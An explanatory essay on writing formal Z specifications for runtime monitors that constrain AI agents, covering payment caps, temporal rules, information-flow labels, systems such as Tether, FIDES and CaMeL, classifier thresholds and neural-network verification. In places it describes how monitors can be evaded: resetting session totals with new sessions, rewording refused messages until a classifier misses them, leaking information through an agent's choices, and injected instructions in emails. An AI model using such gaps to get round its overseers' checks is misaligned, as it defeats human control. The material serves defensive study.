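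An entry in *pending* stays there if no response arrives, like LeanGuard's dispatch reservation. Releasing it after a timeout without checking the ledger could let the agent spend the same part of the cap twice. The monitor should also never reuse a ticket, because a late duplicate response could otherwise settle the wrong transfer.

### What a history costs

Rules about the past are only as reliable as the log. According to InfoQ, AWS warns that operators need trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and must keep each customer's history separate. The log is also sensitive because it contains the arguments of past calls, so operators have to decide how long to keep it. AWS intends the open-source interpreter for trying out the language rather than for production.

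Evaluation can also slow down as the log grows. A Z author can often avoid this by replacing the log with a summary that gives the same decisions. For the cap, the summary is the number *spent*. For the email rule, the monitor needs only the times of the last three emails, and it refuses a fourth if the oldest is less than an hour old.

A summary also makes the specification easier to check. The small bank from the section on checking has 90 possible transfer calls, so there are up to 729,000 possible logs of three calls. If the state holds only the balances and *spent*, the bank has at most 330 states, however many calls the agent makes.

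Cedar's automated analysis doesn't cover temporal conditions, and InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. A bank can use a solver to check whether a new Cedar policy allows anything the old one blocked, but not if the policy depends on earlier calls. OpenShell's developers chose Cedar partly for this kind of comparison, and Raman lists temporal policies among the OpenShell features still to come.

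AWS has since begun to offer some analysis of sequences. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson says Greenlight's solver searches the possible orders of tool calls for one that breaks a rule, before the rules take effect. The rules can depend on earlier events in the task. Dickson notes that the analysis assumes tools report accurately what they did, so it doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". The solver also returns no answer to some questions.

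A bigger gap for the payments agent is that Dogwood's counts and sums each cover only one session, as AWS's documentation states. The program that calls the gateway supplies the session identifier, so it can reset the total by starting a new session. AWS therefore warns against relying on a rate limit to stop a determined caller. Mira's bank would have to tie the session to her login, as with the Model Context Protocol's identifiers.

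The total also resets when an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, because AgentCore ends the active sessions and each new session starts with an empty history. If Mira's agent has spent 4,000 and the bank lowers the cap to 3,000, the agent may be able to spend another 3,000.

Dogwood can't enforce a limit of 6,000 shared by Mira's and Tom's agents while the agents work in separate sessions. A Z specification can require the total of *spent + reserved* across all the firm's sessions to stay within 6,000, but every reservation then has to go through one shared counter, and agents may have to wait for each other. The firm could instead give each agent a fixed limit of 3,000. This needs no coordination, but Mira's agent couldn't use what Tom's leaves unspent.

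### Duties to act eventually

A monitor that checks one call at a time can't enforce SOTERIA's rule that an agent must read each file back after writing it. An agent that hasn't yet read the file back hasn't broken the rule, no matter how many calls it has made since writing it, because its next call may be the read. The monitor therefore can't prevent a violation by refusing a call. Computer scientists call such rules liveness properties, and InfoQ reports that support for them is on Dogwood's roadmap.

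The rule becomes checkable when the task ends. A Z author can keep a set of files that the agent has written but not yet read back, and treat finishing the task as an operation:

```
┌─ Finish ──────────────────────────
│ ΞFiles
├───────────────────────────────────
│ unread = ∅
└───────────────────────────────────
```

Writing a file adds it to *unread*, and reading it removes it. The monitor can refuse Finish and return the name of the unread file to the model, but the model may still not read the file.

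Agent-C can use After to require an agent to close every file it opens. Before each call, a solver checks whether some continuation of the record would satisfy every rule. Opening a file passes this check because the agent can still close it. But if another rule forbids closing the audit file, Agent-C blocks the agent from opening it, because no continuation could then satisfy both rules. When the model tries to finish, the solver tests the record with an end marker added. If a file is still open, the run ends with an error status.

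Even if a compliant ending exists, the agent may be unable to reach it, since the storage server might fail before the agent closes the file. SOTERIA can test the read-back rule on a plan because its plans contain no loops, so every branch has an end. It tests the completed calls again when the task ends.

The host program would have to perform the read itself to guarantee it. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, study programs that can cause actions as well as suppress them, and point out that these abilities determine which policies a program can enforce. A host could easily read the file when the agent tries to finish. Making an overdue rent payment for the agent is harder, because the host would need the payee and the amount from a trusted source, and the payment would still have to fit under the cap.

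## Limits on where data may go

An agent can obey its limits on amounts, order and totals and still reveal private information. Doshi and colleagues describe an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The user, here called Mira, has a clinic appointment at noon that clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting to 3 p.m. and emails Bob, mentioning what the appointment is for. Doshi and colleagues' rule against this makes the details of every event private from anyone who isn't attending it.

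### Labels and clearances

The rule is easy to write in Z if every piece of information already has a label:

```
[PERSON, EVENT, ITEM]

┌─ Labels ──────────────────────────────────────
│ label : ITEM ⇸ ℙ EVENT
│ clearance : PERSON → ℙ EVENT
└───────────────────────────────────────────────

┌─ Send ────────────────────────────────────────
│ ΞLabels
│ to? : PERSON
│ message? : ℙ ITEM
├───────────────────────────────────────────────
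│ message? ⊆ dom label
│ ∀ i : message? • label(i) ⊆ clearance(to?)
└───────────────────────────────────────────────
```

An item is a piece of data, such as the title of an event. Its label is the set of events whose details it reveals. A person's clearance is the set of events they are attending, which the monitor reads from the calendar server. Bob's clearance includes the meeting but not the clinic appointment, so the agent may send him the meeting's new time but not the appointment's title. A public holiday can have the empty label, which every clearance covers. If an email has several recipients, each recipient's clearance must cover the item's label.

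Data can also get out through calendar edits. The agent could change the title of the shared meeting to "Moved because of Mira's clinic visit", so edits need the same condition as email, applied to every attendee. The agent could also add Bob to the clinic appointment, which would raise his clearance. The schema for edits therefore needs the line *clearance′ = clearance*, and inviting people needs a separate operation that only Mira can perform.

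### The label that nobody supplies

A real email is a single string that the model composes, such as "Mira is at the clinic at noon. Could we meet at 3?" The calendar server can label its own entries but has no label for this new string. Because the string isn't in *dom label*, Send blocks it, along with every other email the model writes.

The monitor can't take the label from the model, for the same reason that it can't take the client's identity from the model. It could search the string for the appointment's title, but it would miss a paraphrase such as "Mira is seeing a doctor". Recognizing paraphrases requires a text classifier, which the next section covers.

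The cautious answer is to give the text the labels of everything in the model's context, meaning all the text the model has received so far. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that nothing more precise is currently safe to assume, because nobody knows how to calculate which inputs a model's output reflects. With TEXT as another basic type, the Z version is:

```
┌─ Context ─────────────────────────
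│ Labels
│ seen : ℙ EVENT
└───────────────────────────────────

┌─ Read ────────────────────────────
│ ΔContext
│ ΞLabels
│ item? : ITEM
├───────────────────────────────────
│ item? ∈ dom label
│ seen′ = seen ∪ label(item?)
└───────────────────────────────────

┌─ SendText ────────────────────────
│ ΞContext
│ to? : PERSON
│ text? : TEXT
├───────────────────────────────────
│ seen ⊆ clearance(to?)
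└───────────────────────────────────
```

The history variable *seen* starts empty and grows as the agent reads. The predicate of SendText doesn't include *text?*, so the agent can't get an email past the check by rewording a private detail, or even by leaving the detail out so that the email is harmless.

The user's own messages need labels too. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) treats them as public by default. If Mira typed the appointment's title into her request, that default would leave *seen* empty, and the agent could repeat the title to Bob.

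### What caution costs

Suppose Mira's calendar has 40 entries. One is the clinic appointment, and the other 39 have the empty label, so the whole company may see them. If the agent calls a tool that lists all 40, *seen* becomes {clinic}. Only Mira is attending the appointment, so the agent can email only her for the rest of the session, even about the company picnic.

Reading fewer entries helps only if the agent happens to miss the private one. An agent that reads 10 of the 40 entries at random has a 1 in 4 chance of reading the private one, but an agent that has to resolve the clash at noon will normally read it.

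Doshi and colleagues' rule restricts the agent more, because it makes every event private to non-attendees. If the agent reads about a meeting with Ana and Bob and another with Bob and Carl, it may write only to Bob. After reading all 40 entries, it may write only to people attending all 40 events. Researchers call this label explosion. Once every piece of text has nearly every label, the monitor can no longer use the labels to distinguish harmless text from private text.

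The host program can empty the model's context and reset *seen*. This is safe only if the agent hasn't saved what it read in an unlabelled place, such as a file of notes.

### Tracing where an argument came from

Tracing a value is easier in a program, where each variable gets its value from a known step. SOTERIA, a system by He and colleagues, uses this by having its planner write each plan as a small program. One of its airline rules requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. While checking a plan, the verifier keeps a provenance map, which records the tool calls whose outputs contributed to each variable. If the plan copies the price from the lookup into *amount*, the lookup is one of the sources of *amount*. If the model writes 300 into the plan instead, the lookup is not a source of *amount*, and the plan breaks the rule.

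The calendar needs the opposite condition:

```
lookup ∈ sources(amount)         for the refund
clinicRead ∉ sources(text)       for the email
```

The two conditions need different treatment when the monitor can't determine the sources exactly. Listing too many is safe for the email, because it can only cause an unnecessary refusal, but it is dangerous for the refund. If the monitor counted everything in the model's context as a source, the agent could look up the reservation and then invent any amount. Even an accurate map of the sources shows only that the lookup contributed to the amount, so a plan that doubled the price would still satisfy this rule.

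The map doesn't solve the problem of composed text either. If a plan has a language model write an email with the whole calendar as input, every entry is a possible source of the email's text.

### Labels that follow files

An agent that runs shell commands can move data without naming it in a tool call, for example by running a script that copies a file. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that finds out what a command does by running it in a disposable copy of the file system. The monitor holds back the command's network requests and records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. It uses these calls to infer a series of abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy allows all of these actions, the monitor applies the command's changes to the real system. Otherwise, it discards the changes.

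Tether's labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join, the lowest label that covers both. The sets of events in the calendar example are a lattice in which ⊆ is the ordering and ∪ gives the join. Sistla and colleagues' example policy uses the levels Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, where the join of two levels is the higher one. Tether keeps a label for the agent's context and labels for each file and network address, and updates them as follows:

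| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Read a file into the context | The context gets the join of its own label and the file's |
| Write to a file from the context | The file gets the join of its own label and the context's |
| Copy a file | The copy gets the original's label, joined with one for the destination folder; the context's label stays the same |
| Upload a file | None, but the policy can check the labels first |

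Suppose an agent may upload a public report to an outside site, but not the company's sensitive inventory. The agent uploads the report and then copies the inventory over it. The report is now labeled Sensitive, so when the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether refuses it. Copying the inventory through several temporary files wouldn't avoid the refusal, because each copy passes the label on. According to Sistla and colleagues, monitors that keep a log of events but no labels on files, such as Dogwood, can follow data through only a fixed number of copies.

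The policy and the rules for updating labels are Lean definitions. Sistla and colleagues proved that under their 24-rule policy, data marked Secret never leaves the local hosts, no matter how long the run is. The proof is about abstract actions, so it depends on Tether inferring them correctly from the system calls. An early version missed hard links, which give one file a second name. The researchers discovered this by having another agent attack the system.

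Tether treats anything a program writes as if it may depend on everything the program has read. This is safe but can block harmless work. A search with *grep -r* opens every file in a folder, including secret ones, even if the agent never uses their contents. In tests, Tether blocked 74 harmless runs, 17 of them because of reads like this.

With Tether, Mira's agent could back up a private calendar file and still email Bob, because copying the file doesn't put its contents in the model's context. But if the agent displayed the file, the context would take on the file's label, and the agent would be as restricted as the one that listed all 40 entries.

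### Asking the user

Doshi and colleagues' rule lets users confirm privacy labels, and a tool can mark a piece of data "unsure" so that the agent has to ask. Mira could confirm that only the clinic appointment is private. But once the agent has read that entry, it needs her permission for each email:

```
seen ⊆ clearance(to?) ∨ (to?, text?) ∈ released
```

This line replaces the predicate in SendText, and *released* is the set of recipients and exact texts that Mira has approved on a screen the model doesn't control. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches all runs up to a chosen length. The analyser quickly found runs that leaked private data by email when there was no policy. It found none once confirmation steps were added in the right places, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the attendees.

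Declassification means deliberately lowering the confidentiality label of private data. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) decided against letting users declassify data in general, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. For example, Mira might tell Bob, but not a client, about the clinic. Their agent, Prudentia, instead asks for approval of the individual call.

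Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. For these labels, Kolluri and colleagues do let the user vouch for the data itself. If an email from outside contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

Frequent approval requests are themselves a risk, because people start to approve them without reading. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that agents needed on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals over the tasks it completed. An agent that asked only when a label check failed needed 32.4 and completed as many tasks.

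### Keeping private data away from the planner

Much of the downside comes from having one model both read the data and choose the tool calls. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, separate these jobs. They do so mainly to stop an attacker from steering the agent with instructions hidden in an email or a web page, but the separation can also protect private data.

In CaMeL, a planning model writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks which values depend on which others, and checks the policy at each tool call (Zhou and Zhang, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026). If Mira asks the agent to move her noon meeting with Bob to 3 and tell him, the program finds the meeting, changes its time and emails Bob the new time. It never uses the clinic entry, so the email doesn't get that entry's label. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes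 that Python's dynamic types and exceptions make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

Kolluri and colleagues say that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. That would rule out a request such as "resolve any clashes this week", because the right calls depend on what is in the calendar. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues designed, allows some dependence. Suppose its planner has already read about the meeting with Bob:

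1. The planner asks for the other events at noon. Showing it the clinic entry would add to the context's label, so FIDES stores the entry in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, whether the hidden entry overlaps the meeting. It restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planner looks at the answer, "yes". The answer has the clinic label, but FIDES also records its type, so a policy can make an exception for an answer that carries at most one bit of information.
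4. The planner moves the meeting and asks Bob whether 3 would suit him.

The planner can't reveal the appointment's title because it never received the title. It could use the second model to draft the email from the hidden entry, but the draft would have the clinic label, so the monitor would block the email to Bob.

The separation recovers some of the tasks that label checks block, but not all. Costa and colleagues measured the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents built on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

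| Tasks | No checks | Checks using the label of the whole context | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES did worse on travel because the policy there blocked little to begin with and GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With the stronger OpenAI model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. In these tests, FIDES hid data only because it was untrustworthy, not because it was private, so the results don't show how many tasks a calendar agent would fail to complete.

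Later systems extend these designs. Prudentia gives the planner the policy so that it can look for a plan that won't need approval. *SPA* (2026) tracks labels across a user's successive requests. It also gives each result the labels of the step's inputs and of the data that determined whether the step would run. FlowSeal, the monitor in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), tracks which private records the agent may have used. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something, a checker compares the text with those records. This could let a harmless email through after the agent has read the clinic entry, provided the checker can recognize a paraphrase.

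Microsoft has added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the calendar tool, the agent could send Bob anything in Mira's calendar. The Z schema has the safer default, because Send and Read both reject an item that isn't in *dom label*.

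### Why one run is not enough

Mira might want Bob to learn nothing at all about the appointment, including that it exists. This is an example of noninterference, which requires that what an observer sees doesn't depend on private data. There are four possible runs, in all of which Mira has a noon meeting with Bob:

| | The agent asks Bob to move the meeting | The agent sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
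| Mira has a clinic appointment at noon | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| Mira has no other appointment | Run 3 | Run 4 |

An agent that always emails Bob can produce runs 1 and 3. Bob gets the same email in both, so he learns nothing about the appointment. He also learns nothing from an agent that never emails him, which can produce runs 2 and 4. The agent that resolves clashes produces runs 1 and 4. If Bob knows how it works, he can infer from the email that Mira has something else at noon.

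No predicate on a single run can allow the first two agents and exclude the third. It would have to accept runs 1 and 3 for the agent that always emails, and runs 2 and 4 for the silent one. It would then accept both runs of the agent that resolves clashes. Noninterference has to compare two runs:

```
∀ r, s : runs • public(r) = public(s) ⇒ bobSees(r) = bobSees(s)
```

Here *public(r)* is everything in run r that Bob is allowed to know in advance. Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2010) calls a condition on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Sistla and colleagues cite it to explain why Tether, which observes one run at a time, can't precisely guarantee noninterference.

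The formula can't be a precondition of Send, because the monitor can observe only the current run. A Z author can still state it as a theorem about the whole specification and try to prove it before the agent runs. Zhou and Zhang report machine-checked noninterference results for LLMbda, a formal model of conversations and generated code.

A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule on each run. Costa and colleagues say this would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after a tool call that might have read private data. Mira's agent could then no longer resolve clashes, because it would have to stay silent after checking her noon slot even if the slot was empty. If it stayed silent only when the slot was taken, Bob could infer from its silence that she was busy.

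Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a weaker property, explicit secrecy. A run passes the test for this property if repeating exactly the same steps with different private data would produce the same publicly visible results. Suppose one step forwards the noon entry to Bob. The run fails because the same step would send him different text if the clinic appointment were a dentist's appointment. If the step instead sends "Could we meet at 3?", Bob receives the same email both times and the run passes, even though the agent would have taken different steps if Mira had been free.

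Information can still leak through the agent's choices. One email about a calendar clash reveals little, but ten yes-or-no answers about a hidden calendar entry can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. A planner that has those answers could pass them on through the meeting times it chooses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each labelled input. A policy could then limit the total, if someone finds a reliable way to calculate those estimates for a language model.

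## Rules that depend on a learned component

A monitor that stops every email about Mira's clinic appointment, however the agent words it, must recognize paraphrases, which requires a trained model. Learned components affect a specification in other ways too. A language model chooses the calls, and some rules contain words such as "misleading" that only a person or a trained model can apply. An agent with a shell can run programs that nobody has reviewed. People also describe learned components by their error rates, which aren't properties of any single call. Z handles some of these cases much better than others.

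### The model that chooses the calls

This is about the most that an author can safely write about the language model behind the payments agent:

```
CALL ::= transfer ⟨⟨ACCOUNT × ACCOUNT × ℕ⟩⟩ | enquiry ⟨⟨ACCOUNT⟩⟩

┌─ Choose ──────────────────────────
│ context? : TEXT
│ call! : CALL
└───────────────────────────────────
```

The schema has no predicate, so it means only that the model receives some text and produces some call. Even this relies on the host program to discard malformed output. The specification writer would like to add a predicate requiring that when Mira asks the agent to pay her rent, the call pays her landlord, but nobody can guarantee that it would hold. AWS advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted actor because they can't predict or guarantee its decisions.

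A schema this weak still supports useful proofs, such as the earlier one that nobody except the client loses money. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves a similar result for a system in which several agents propose changes and a separate component makes only those that preserve every invariant. The invariants hold even if a proposal results from a hallucination, a planted instruction or a deliberate attack. Because these proofs assume nothing about the model, the bank can switch models without redoing them.

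The proofs don't guarantee that the model chooses well. A rent payment sent to the shop by mistake can satisfy every line of Transfer, like the earlier payment to a fraudster. A specification limits only the effects of the model's choices, so the bank can promise Mira that a confused agent will send at most 5,000 in a session, but not that the money will go to the right people.

### Words that Z can name but not define

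Suppose the agent can also send messages to clients, and the bank wants none of them to be misleading. The rule is easy to write:

```
│ misleading : ℙ TEXT

┌─ SendMessage ─────────────────────
│ ΞBank
│ to? : CLIENT
│ text? : TEXT
├───────────────────────────────────
│ text? ∉ misleading
└───────────────────────────────────
```

The types are correct, and the precondition contains no quantifier. But no program can evaluate it, because nothing determines which texts belong to *misleading*. With the rule about hidden security alerts, a program could at least test any one text.

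The declaration also gives programmers too much freedom. Any set of texts satisfies it, including the empty set, and a monitor that uses the empty set lets every message through. The author could list some known members of the set, such as "Your investment cannot lose value". That would rule out the empty set but leave every other text undecided.

A fixed set of texts is the wrong type anyway. "Your transfer has gone through" is true after a successful payment and misleading after a refusal, so the set has to depend on the state, and often on what the reader already knows. The author can make part of the rule precise by replacing free text with structured statements:

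```
STATEMENT ::= paid ⟨⟨ACCOUNT × ℕ⟩⟩ | refused ⟨⟨ACCOUNT × ℕ⟩⟩
```

The host program turns each statement into a fixed sentence, and the monitor requires every *paid* statement to match a payment in its log. The agent therefore can't report a payment that never happened. It can still mislead Mira by leaving something out, for example by reporting a payment but not an earlier refusal.

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a tool that translates natural-language rules into Dogwood and sets aside those it can't translate. One such rule is that agents should always act in the customer's best financial interest. AWS explains that this rule contains no condition on any action, field or user, and recommends putting it in the agent's instructions, evaluations and training instead.

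The tool also sets aside a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays, because Dogwood has no days of the week or holiday calendar. A Z author could express this ban by declaring a set of dates and listing its members, but no such list exists for a rule about the customer's best interest.

A bank can replace the undefined word with a record of somebody's judgment. In another of AWS's examples, a refund above $500 requires a supervisor to have approved that charge within the past 30 minutes. The monitor can check that the approval exists, but not whether the supervisor was right to give it.

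Even this works only for text that passes through a tool. Sankar and colleagues point out that LeanGuard can't stop an attack whose harm lies in the agent's reply, such as medical advice that ignores a patient's allergy. The bank could send replies through a monitored tool, but the monitor would still need a way to judge them.

### A classifier in place of the word

A classifier, which is a program trained to sort inputs into categories, gives the monitor something to compute. One of the Dogwood policies that AWS shows forbids an agent to file a dispute whose description contains a US Social Security number. The policy sends the description to a content-checking service and refuses the call if the service reports a confidence of at least 0.2. The bank's written rule gave no threshold, so the translation tool used the default for that check. In Z, with the score as a percentage, a similar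 check for misleading messages would be:

```
│ score : TEXT → 0 .. 100

flagged == {t : TEXT | score(t) ≥ 20}
```

The notation 0 .. 100 means the set of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and == defines a name for a set. If SendMessage requires *text? ∉ flagged*, the monitor can evaluate the condition for every message. An author can also prove that no message in *flagged* is ever sent, but this doesn't prove that no message in *misleading* is sent, which is what the bank cares about.

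Some invented figures show how far apart the two sets can be. Of 10,000 messages, 100 are misleading. The classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Five misleading messages reach clients, and the theorem remains true. The monitor also stops 198 harmless messages, about two thirds of all the messages it stops. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages were misleading, the same classifier would stop about 21 harmless messages for every misleading one. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more misleading messages through.

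An agent that receives a refusal can also reword its message and try again. If the classifier had an independent 5% chance of missing each version, the probability that at least one of ten attempts would get through is 40%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that learns from each refusal could succeed more often. The author can limit this risk by adding a history variable that counts refusals and a rule that ends the session after three. Under the same independence assumption, this reduces the probability to 14%.

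A classifier is safest as an additional restriction, joined to the other conditions with "and". The ownership rule and the cap then hold even if every score is wrong. If the bank skipped Mira's approval whenever the score was low, a wrong score could let through a payment that needed her approval. The bank should also record which version of the classifier it uses, since an update can change the members of *flagged* without any edit to the policy.

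### Tools whose effects the arguments do not reveal

The schema for Transfer can describe what the tool does because its arguments name two accounts and an amount. A shell command is less informative. *python report.py* is the same text whether the file adds up a column of figures or emails Mira's bank statements to a stranger. If the agent wrote the file itself, a learned component also chose what the program does. Without further information, the most an author can write is:

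```
[PATH]

Disk ≙ [files : PATH ⇸ TEXT]
Run  ≙ [ΔBank; ΔDisk; command? : TEXT]
```

Run permits any valid after-state. Before allowing a command, a monitor that wants to protect the balances would have to know that every permitted result leaves them alone:

```
∀ Bank′; Disk′ • Run ⇒ balance′ = balance
```

This is false for every command, including one that prints the date, so the monitor has to refuse them all.

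The gate in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies a similar test to models of the tools, and admits a call only with a proof that the call keeps the contract. The guarantee holds for any sequence of calls and proposed proofs that an agent submits. The test can refuse a call that would have been harmless. But the paper proves that, relative to those models, any safe rule working from the same information must be at least as strict, so the bank has to know more about what commands can do before it can allow more of them.

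LeanGuard also relies on models of tools. For the DTap benchmark, Sankar and colleagues reviewed contracts for 199 tools. Each contract lists the resources that a call reads or changes. LeanGuard stopped 24,461 calls in attack episodes across six domains, and 13% of those calls used tools whose effects it couldn't model, such as general shell commands.

A better solution than refusing everything is to restrict what the shell can reach. Suppose the operating system cuts off the network, allows writing only in one folder, and keeps the bank's password out of reach. The author can then write a much stronger schema:

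```
│ work : ℙ PATH

┌─ RunConfined ─────────────────────
│ ΞBank
│ ΔDisk
│ command? : TEXT
├───────────────────────────────────
│ work ⩤ files′ = work ⩤ files
└───────────────────────────────────
```

The symbol ⩤ removes entries from a table, so *work ⩤ files* is every file outside the work folder. The last line requires those files to stay the same. The schema holds for every command as long as the operating system enforces the restrictions, so nobody has to read *report.py*. The agent can still delete everything in the work folder, and the bank has to decide whether that matters.

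*Proof-Carrying Contracts* also discusses restricting an agent's access, which can make it easier to show that the models are accurate while still allowing useful calls. Tether's disposable copy is an alternative for commands that need wider access.

### Rates of error

Suppose a manager requires that the agent's choice of payee be wrong in fewer than 1% of payments. No single payment can break this rule, because one mistake is compatible with an error rate of 0.5% or 50%. The rule describes a distribution of runs, most of which haven't happened yet.

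An author can put counters in the state instead:

```
┌─ Record ──────────────────────────
│ payments, mistakes : ℕ
├───────────────────────────────────
│ 100 ∗ mistakes ≤ payments
└───────────────────────────────────
```

A program can check this invariant, but it covers only the payments made so far. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 40 payments, and one mistake that early breaks the invariant. A monitor can't enforce the invariant, because the bank learns about a wrong payee only after the payment, perhaps from Mira's complaint. The condition *mistakes < 3* in Transfer is more useful because it makes the monitor refuse further payments after the third confirmed mistake, whatever the true error rate.

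The bank needs a sample to find out whether the true rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or more, 299 independent payments would all be free of mistakes less than 5% of the time. Testing 299 payments without a mistake is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%, provided that the tests resemble the payments clients will request.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts*, a framework that Bhardwaj introduced earlier in 2026, makes the probabilities part of the specification. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, restate its definitions. A contract has preconditions, hard constraints that the agent must never break, and soft constraints that it may break for a short time. The soft score at each turn is the share of soft constraints that hold. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters p, δ and k if, given that the preconditions held at the start:

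- with probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every turn; and
- with probability at least p, whenever the soft score drops below 1 − δ, it is back to at least 1 − δ within k turns.

With ten soft constraints, δ = 0.2 and k = 3, an agent that meets only seven of them has three turns to get back to eight. Z can express both conditions as predicates over the log of a single run. The probability is over all possible runs, and a monitor has access to only one. A hard constraint that a monitor can enforce, such as the session cap, doesn't need a probability, as long as the monitor works and the facts it relies on are true.

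The error rates of two classifiers can be multiplied only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose the bank adds a second classifier that also misses 5 of the 100 misleading messages. If the two made independent mistakes, they would both miss an average of only 0.25 of the 100 messages. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested for independence in 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks in which at least one failed. If the two classifiers overlapped that much, they would both miss about 4.7 of the 100 messages, so the second would catch almost none of the messages the first missed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

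A bank can avoid the assumption by adding up the stages' failure probabilities. A chain of four stages that each work 90% of the time works at least 60% of the time, however the failures overlap. But if each stage works 75% of the time, this method guarantees nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues get better guarantees by measuring how often stages succeed together. In one four-stage system, extending the measurements from ten quantities to fourteen raised the guaranteed success rate from 24.6% to 41.2%.

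### Bounds for a single prompt

For one fixed prompt, researchers can calculate bounds from the language model. The model generates its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Listing every response is infeasible because, with 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens.

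Sampling responses can also miss rare harms. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which no sampled response was harmful, so the lower bound on the probability of harm was zero. Its method instead steers the search toward harmful responses and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, however poorly the steering works.

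*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier of the same name that also calculates an upper bound. It repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished response and tests each finished one with a fixed program. Suppose the responses that pass have a total probability of 0.90 so far and those that fail have 0.04. The responses that make up the remaining 0.06 could pass or fail, so the probability of passing is between 0.90 and 0.96. A bank that requires 0.99 can already reject the model for this prompt.

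Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. With the same budget, it proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did. The bounds are mathematically sound, but they apply only to what the test program measures. If that program is a classifier, the five messages it missed count as safe. The payments agent also has no fixed prompt, because its context includes emails that anyone can write. BEAVER can sample prompts from a distribution and give a statistical guarantee, but somebody has to choose a distribution that matches what the agent will read.

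### Where people have proved conditions on neural networks

None of this means that a learned component can't have a schema. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) states the standard problem in the same form as an operation's contract. For a network f, a precondition P and a postcondition Q, it asks whether:

```
∀ x : ℝᵐ • P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))
```

Here x is a list of m real numbers. Suppose the bank's fraud-detection service is a small network with two numeric inputs, the amount of a payment and the number of earlier payments to the same payee. Its output is a risk score, and the bank refuses payments that score above 7. The bank wants small payments to familiar payees to go through:

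```
amount? ≤ 100 ∧ 10 ≤ earlier? ≤ 1000 ⇒ risk! ≤ 7
```

VNN-LIB is the usual language for such conditions. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give it a formal grammar and a type system. A query declares the network's inputs and outputs and then constrains them, much as a Z schema does. By convention it describes a counterexample, so the last line below reverses the bank's requirement:

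```
(declare-network fraud
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0)  (<= X[0] 100.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 10.0) (<= X[1] 1000.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 7.0))
```

If a solver proves that no values satisfy all three assertions, the requirement holds for every input in the range. The new version of VNN-LIB also lets a query use the same network twice, so the bank could check whether a larger payment to the same payee ever gets a lower score. This compares two runs, as noninterference does, but the solver analyzes the whole network instead of one run at a time.

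Solvers can answer many such questions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. One set of problems concerns networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The competition also included problems about whether small changes to an image's pixels can change the answer of a classifier with 138 million parameters.

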